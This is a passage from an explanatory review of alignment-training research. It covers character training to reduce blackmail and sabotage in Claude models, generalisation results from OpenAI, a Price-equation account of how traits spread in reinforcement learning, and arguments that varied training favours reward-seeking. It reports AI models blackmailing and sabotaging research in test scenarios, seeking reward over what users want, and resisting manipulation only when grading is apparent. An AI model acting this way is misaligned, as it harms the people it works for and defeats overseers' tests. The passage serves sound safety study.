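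Kutasov and colleagues think Sonnet 4 misbehaved because its safety training was almost entirely ordinary chat, so in an unfamiliar agent scenario it fell back on what it had learned from pretraining, which includes many stories about AIs that turn on people.

Results from a test about sabotaging cancer research support this explanation. Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. A name should not affect whether sabotage is wrong, so the good behaviour seems to have depended partly on the model playing the character called Claude. A prompt that casts the model as someone else could weaken that behaviour.

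If the explanation is right, training on stories about well-behaved AIs should reduce blackmail. The researchers trained base models on such stories, none of them specifically about blackmail, and on invented documents about Claude's constitution. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. In a Haiku-sized model, the benefit of the constitution documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

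The models still hadn't fully taken on the character. They answered questions about what Claude believes differently from questions about what they themselves believe, and this gap remained even in Opus 4.5.

Most of this concerns temptation more than manipulation. Nobody in these scenarios tries to argue or flatter the model into blackmail, and a model could learn to pass up such opportunities and still be easy to persuade. The researchers themselves consider it sensible to train directly on a narrow weakness, such as susceptibility to one jailbreak.

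### Does character training generalise?

Seven months later, another part of Anthropic was less hopeful. Jack Lindsey, a co-author of the persona selection account, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

This general judgement is compatible with the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why*, which compared particular sets of training data. There too, the most obvious training data generalised poorly, and good results depended on careful choices about the data's content. A developer who knows only that a model has had character training therefore can't assume that the training will carry over to new settings.

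OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, reports a larger test of generalisation. The researchers wrote realistic conversations that tested 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields, such as health and law. They replaced 5 percent of a model's usual reinforcement-learning data with these conversations and compared that model with one given the same amount of ordinary training.

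The model trained with the new data did better on 44 of 53 independently built tests, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on 3. When the added conversations were only about health, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks, so practice on the test topics can't explain all of the improvement.

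Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that the trained model was harder to steer towards harmful behaviour with prompts, and that it kept more of its good behaviour after further training on inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. They say more work is needed to find out why.

Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, however, the average rank correlation between two alignment tests was only 0.11, well below the 0.3 that Mischel found discouraging in people. So the same training can improve many kinds of behaviour at once even though a model's rank on one test only weakly predicts its rank on another. This could happen if the training modestly strengthens a shared tendency, while most of the differences between models are specific to each test.

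### Which traits reinforcement learning spreads

These studies started with traits that the researchers wanted, but reinforcement learning can also spread traits that nobody chose. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology for a similar purpose.

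A simple version of the equation works as follows. Let $s(r)$ be 1 if a response $r$ shows the trait and 0 otherwise, and let $m(r)$ be the factor by which training multiplies the probability of that response. Since the probabilities of all responses to a prompt must still add up to 1, $m$ averages 1, and the share of responses with the trait changes by

$$\Delta T = \text{E}[m\,s] - \text{E}[s] = \text{Cov}(m, s)$$

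A trait becomes more common during training if the responses that show it tend to gain probability, even if the trait itself earns no reward. If a grader rewards warm replies, and replies that agree with the user tend to be warmer, agreement will increase along with warmth.

If a share $p$ of the responses show the trait, and training multiplies the probability of those responses by $m_1$ on average and of the others by $m_0$, the equation becomes

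$$\Delta T = p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance within a prompt, the same quantity that separates model A from model B. Reinforcement learning commonly compares several responses to the same prompt and learns from the differences in their scores. If the score depends only on whether the model gives in, a prompt on which it always gives in or always resists provides no signal. If the model gives in 0.1 percent of the time, only 1.6 percent of groups of 16 responses will contain a failure.

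Boundary items should therefore provide most of the direct training signal about resistance. On other prompts, any change must come from generalisation, or from a method that shows the model better responses than it would produce itself. This may be one reason documents and written examples are useful before reinforcement learning starts.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports that the equation tracked an unrewarded trait very closely in an artificial setting where the researchers controlled how strongly the trait correlated with good responses. But the equation is an identity, so it should match once someone has measured how the probabilities changed. Predicting which traits will spread is harder, because it requires knowing in advance which ones will correlate with reward.

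### Why varied training can favour seeking reward

The OpenAI and Anthropic experiments both suggest that varied training helps good conduct generalise. In one Anthropic experiment, adding more varied system prompts and definitions of unneeded tools to ordinary harmful requests made the model's behaviour in the agent scenarios improve faster. However, varied training may also encourage models to seek reward. Apollo Research's framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, and seeking reward is one of them.

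A rough calculation shows how a general strategy can overtake a narrow one that started out more common. Suppose training has 1,000 rounds, and each round multiplies the odds of any strategy that works on its task by 1.01. A narrow strategy works on one kind of task, and a general one works on all of them. If there is only one kind of task, both gain equally, and whichever was more common at the start stays ahead. With ten equally common kinds, each narrow strategy gains in only 100 rounds, while the general one gains in all 1,000. The general strategy's odds then grow about 7,750 times as much ($1.01^{900}$), which is enough to overtake a narrow strategy that started out 1,000 times as common.

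*Physics of RL*, an earlier post with a more developed toy model, similarly concludes that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very rare. A comment on the post adds that this happens only if what the model learns on one task transfers to the others.

Honesty and concern for users are general strategies too, so the same argument can favour them. The outcome depends partly on the grader. If good conduct always earned the highest score, seeking reward would have no advantage. But if the grader sometimes scores a flattering answer above a true one, a model that seeks reward will outscore an honest one on those tasks, and varied training gives it more chances to do so.

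*Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which patterns that are already common gain the most. When two ways of reasoning earn the same reward, the starting model can determine which one becomes more common. This gives a theoretical reason to teach good character before reinforcement learning, as Kutasov and colleagues did, though their experiments didn't test whether doing so prevents reward-seeking.

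The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of o3 from different stages of training and taught each that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find the effect. This was a course project on one model family, so it shows only that such training doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

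A reward-seeking model would be hard to recognise in a test of resistance to manipulation. If it predicted that a grader would penalise giving in, it might refuse in every sample and every paraphrase, then comply when it saw no signs of grading. Repeating the test would make its resistance look more stable. To detect this behaviour, a tester would have to vary the signs of grading while keeping the manipulation the same.

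### From broad improvement to a steady disposition

Broad generalisation is good evidence that training changed something in the model that affects its results across the tests, but weaker evidence that the model will resist manipulation reliably on any one prompt. A study of that reliability would need to sample each prompt many times, use several wordings chosen in advance, and apply kinds of pressure that were absent from training.

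None of these studies seems to report all three together. Maiya et al. come closest on pressure, with eight instructions and a misleading earlier reply, but they measured persona, and their main results include no repeated samples of the same prompt. They did use three wordings in a separate test that asked models which of two traits to adopt. Kutasov et al. and Jagadeesh et al. tested a wide range of new situations, but their main results are averages over many cases.

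The advice training cut Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehavior to about 1 percent, but that average doesn't show how the remaining failures were distributed. They could be spread thinly over all the scenarios, as in model A, or come from a few in which it always misbehaves, as in model B. If they come from a few, more character training might matter less than finding out what those scenarios have in common.
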